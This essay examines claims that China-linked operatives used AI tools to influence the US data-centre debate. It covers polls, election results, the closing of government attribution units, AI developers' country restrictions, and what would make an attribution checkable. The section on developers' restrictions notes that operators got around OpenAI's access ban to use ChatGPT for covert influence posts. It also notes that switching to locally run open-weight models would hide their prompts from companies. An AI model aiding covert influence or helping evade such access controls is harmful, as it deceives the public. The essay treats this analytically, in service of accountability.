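### What the opponents said they were opposing

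Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published in May from a March survey, found that 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, 48% of them strongly, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. When Gallup asked opponents why in April, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned economic costs, including higher utility bills, the complaint the Chinese posts had concentrated on.

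Polls disagree about how many people oppose data centers, probably because they ask different questions. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) cites a Harvard and MIT poll in which only 32% were opposed and 40% were in favour. It is clearer that opposition has grown. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that it rose from 49% in a survey that ended in March to 61% in one that ended in July. In January, X had suspended the accounts that Linvill found, after two or three posts each, so they could hardly have caused that rise.

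On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limiting development in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures they passed included five outright bans and 12 partial ones. Voters' concerns included electricity costs and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the result overstates national opposition. Still, the voters were local residents, and foreign operators can't vote in these elections.

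Politicians who changed their minds gave the same explanation. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze construction in August and said on Fox News that nothing China said had influenced him.

None of this proves that foreign governments had no effect. Linvill told NPR "we haven't found much", but he couldn't rule out that China was quietly paying influencers, though he didn't see why it would need to. He isn't generally reluctant to blame China. In February, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026), in *A New Brood*, judged it "very likely" that a network of AI-assisted accounts posing as Australians, Americans and Filipinos came from China. In the Ford School's *Green*, the Michigan researcher Ben Green argues that turning Americans against data centres would take immense resources that an adversary could use better elsewhere.

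Funding is a more serious lead than bots. Masley (2026) favours economic growth and dislikes much of the opposition. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, he accepts that a billionaire sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party funds small American activist groups, and that in one or two places they helped angry locals to block a project. A July letter to the Justice Department from Rep. Gooden's office (2026) names the China-based businessman Neville Roy Singham and his network. If a foreign government were secretly directing such groups, they would resemble our paid commentator. There would be a strong case for telling the public, but someone would first have to show that the government was directing them.

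### The people who used to check

For several years, parts of the US government did this work. The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force investigated covert foreign campaigns and passed leads to platforms, and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the director of national intelligence, pooled the agencies' knowledge. Drozdiak (2026) reports in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that the Trump administration dismantled both, arguing that they curtailed free speech. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which was meant to counter foreign propaganda, has also closed.

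These attributions raise a reasonable free-speech concern. When an FBI agent tells a company that an account looks foreign, the company may feel pressure to remove it, and the account may turn out to belong to an American. The Supreme Court dismissed the main lawsuit over such contacts in 2024 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had caused the removals they complained of, so it didn't decide when government persuasion becomes coercion.

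DiResta's account of one disputed case is milder than the accusation. The Global Engagement Center sent her election project 15 tips in 2020, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The researchers thought nine were worth raising with a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what the project sent. She says no tip included a request to remove anything. DiResta is defending her own work, but she links to the documents.

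Officials have political interests too. President Trump has repeatedly rejected the intelligence agencies' findings about Russian help in 2016, and this summer he used a televised address to accuse China of interfering in 2020. His interior secretary, Doug Burgum, blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for opposition to data centres. A unit that answers to such officials may find it hard to publish an inconvenient result. France still has a government agency for this work, Viginum, which exposed a Russian network of hundreds of sites in 2024. But Viginum would be in an awkward position if it had to report on the fake accounts that people linked to the French military ran in Africa.

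Companies now do much of the public attribution work. OpenAI and Anthropic report on their own customers, X on its own users, and Graphika and Alethea on what they can observe from outside. A few university groups, such as Clemson's, also continue. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told Bloomberg that as the threat has grown, "we have ramped down". American agencies still assess foreign campaigns, but the public may never see the evidence, as with the report on Russia that Warner and Himes described before the midterms.

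Platforms used to let outsiders check their attributions. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers posts from six networks that it had traced to China and Iran. Stanford's group and the Atlantic Council published their analysis within a week. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) had received no likes. Between 2019 and 2024 the Stanford group published more than 70 such analyses, including some of operations by contractors linked to the Pentagon. By early 2024 X had largely stopped exchanging information with other companies. DiResta finds it remarkable that nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report on the data-centre posts and X's announcement.

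### Whom the developers refuse to serve

AI developers also judge origin more crudely, before a user has written anything. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China or Russia, and Anthropic has similar restrictions. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. It reasoned that such firms might have to share data with their governments or help them in other ways.

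These rules serve national security and commercial purposes, but they are a poor way to identify propaganda. The ownership rule would exclude a Chinese-owned company in Singapore that wants help with its accounts, but would admit the French agency LKM no matter who its clients were.

A strict rule may even cause OpenAI to lose some of its evidence. It could read the operators' work reports only because the operators had got around its ban. The company says that Chinese covert operations emphasise Chinese open-weight models run on their own machines, and that it doesn't know why these two groups used ChatGPT instead. If they switch to those models, no American company will see their prompts.

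### What would make an attribution checkable

An outsider can check an attribution if its maker publishes evidence, says how sure it is of each claim, gives figures for reach, lets somebody independent examine the data, and gives the accused a way to reply. The reports on data centres did unevenly on this:

| Report | Evidence others can check | Stated confidence | Reach | Independent examination | Way to contest it |
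|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Screenshots and descriptions of prompts | Yes, mostly "likely" | Category One for one campaign, a general statement for the other | Linvill matched some posts | None set out |
| Industry lists | Quoted posts | None | Followers of one page | None published | None set out |
| Alethea, July | Names of outlets and some headlines | Not graded | Counts mentions, not readers | Richards reviewed it after publication | None set out |
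| X, August | A few screenshots | "Suspected" | None | Linvill, on his own initiative | None set out |

OpenAI did best, and Linvill's check shows that even a little evidence can be very useful, since he started from a hashtag in a screenshot. Raw prompts and connection records are harder to publish because they contain personal data and operators would learn from them what to hide. A company could still show them to a university laboratory under a confidentiality agreement.

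Confidence matters because an attribution is usually a chain of claims. Suppose an investigator is 90% sure that a group works from China, 80% sure that, if so, it works for a contractor with government clients, and 50% sure that, if both are true, a client ordered these particular posts. The probability that a Chinese government body ordered them is then:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

"Likely from China" is a fair summary of the first claim, but "China is attacking our data centres" is more likely than not false. OpenAI kept most of these links separate in its report, but several of the politicians and headline writers who used the report did not.

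Figures for reach, which platforms already have, would have changed the argument over X's announcement most. Ninety posts in January would have made a poor headline if the announcement had also shown that nobody read them.

The reports neglected the right to reply most. The best available model is a criminal charge, as in the RT case, where prosecutors have to set out their allegations and the accused may answer them in court. Alliance for a Better Utah and Elevate Strategies could at least defend themselves, because O'Leary had named them and NPR looked at the accounts. X published no list, so a real American it had mistaken for one of the 200 would have no way to find out. X could privately tell each account's owner and give the full list to outside researchers, so both could check its work without exposing anybody.
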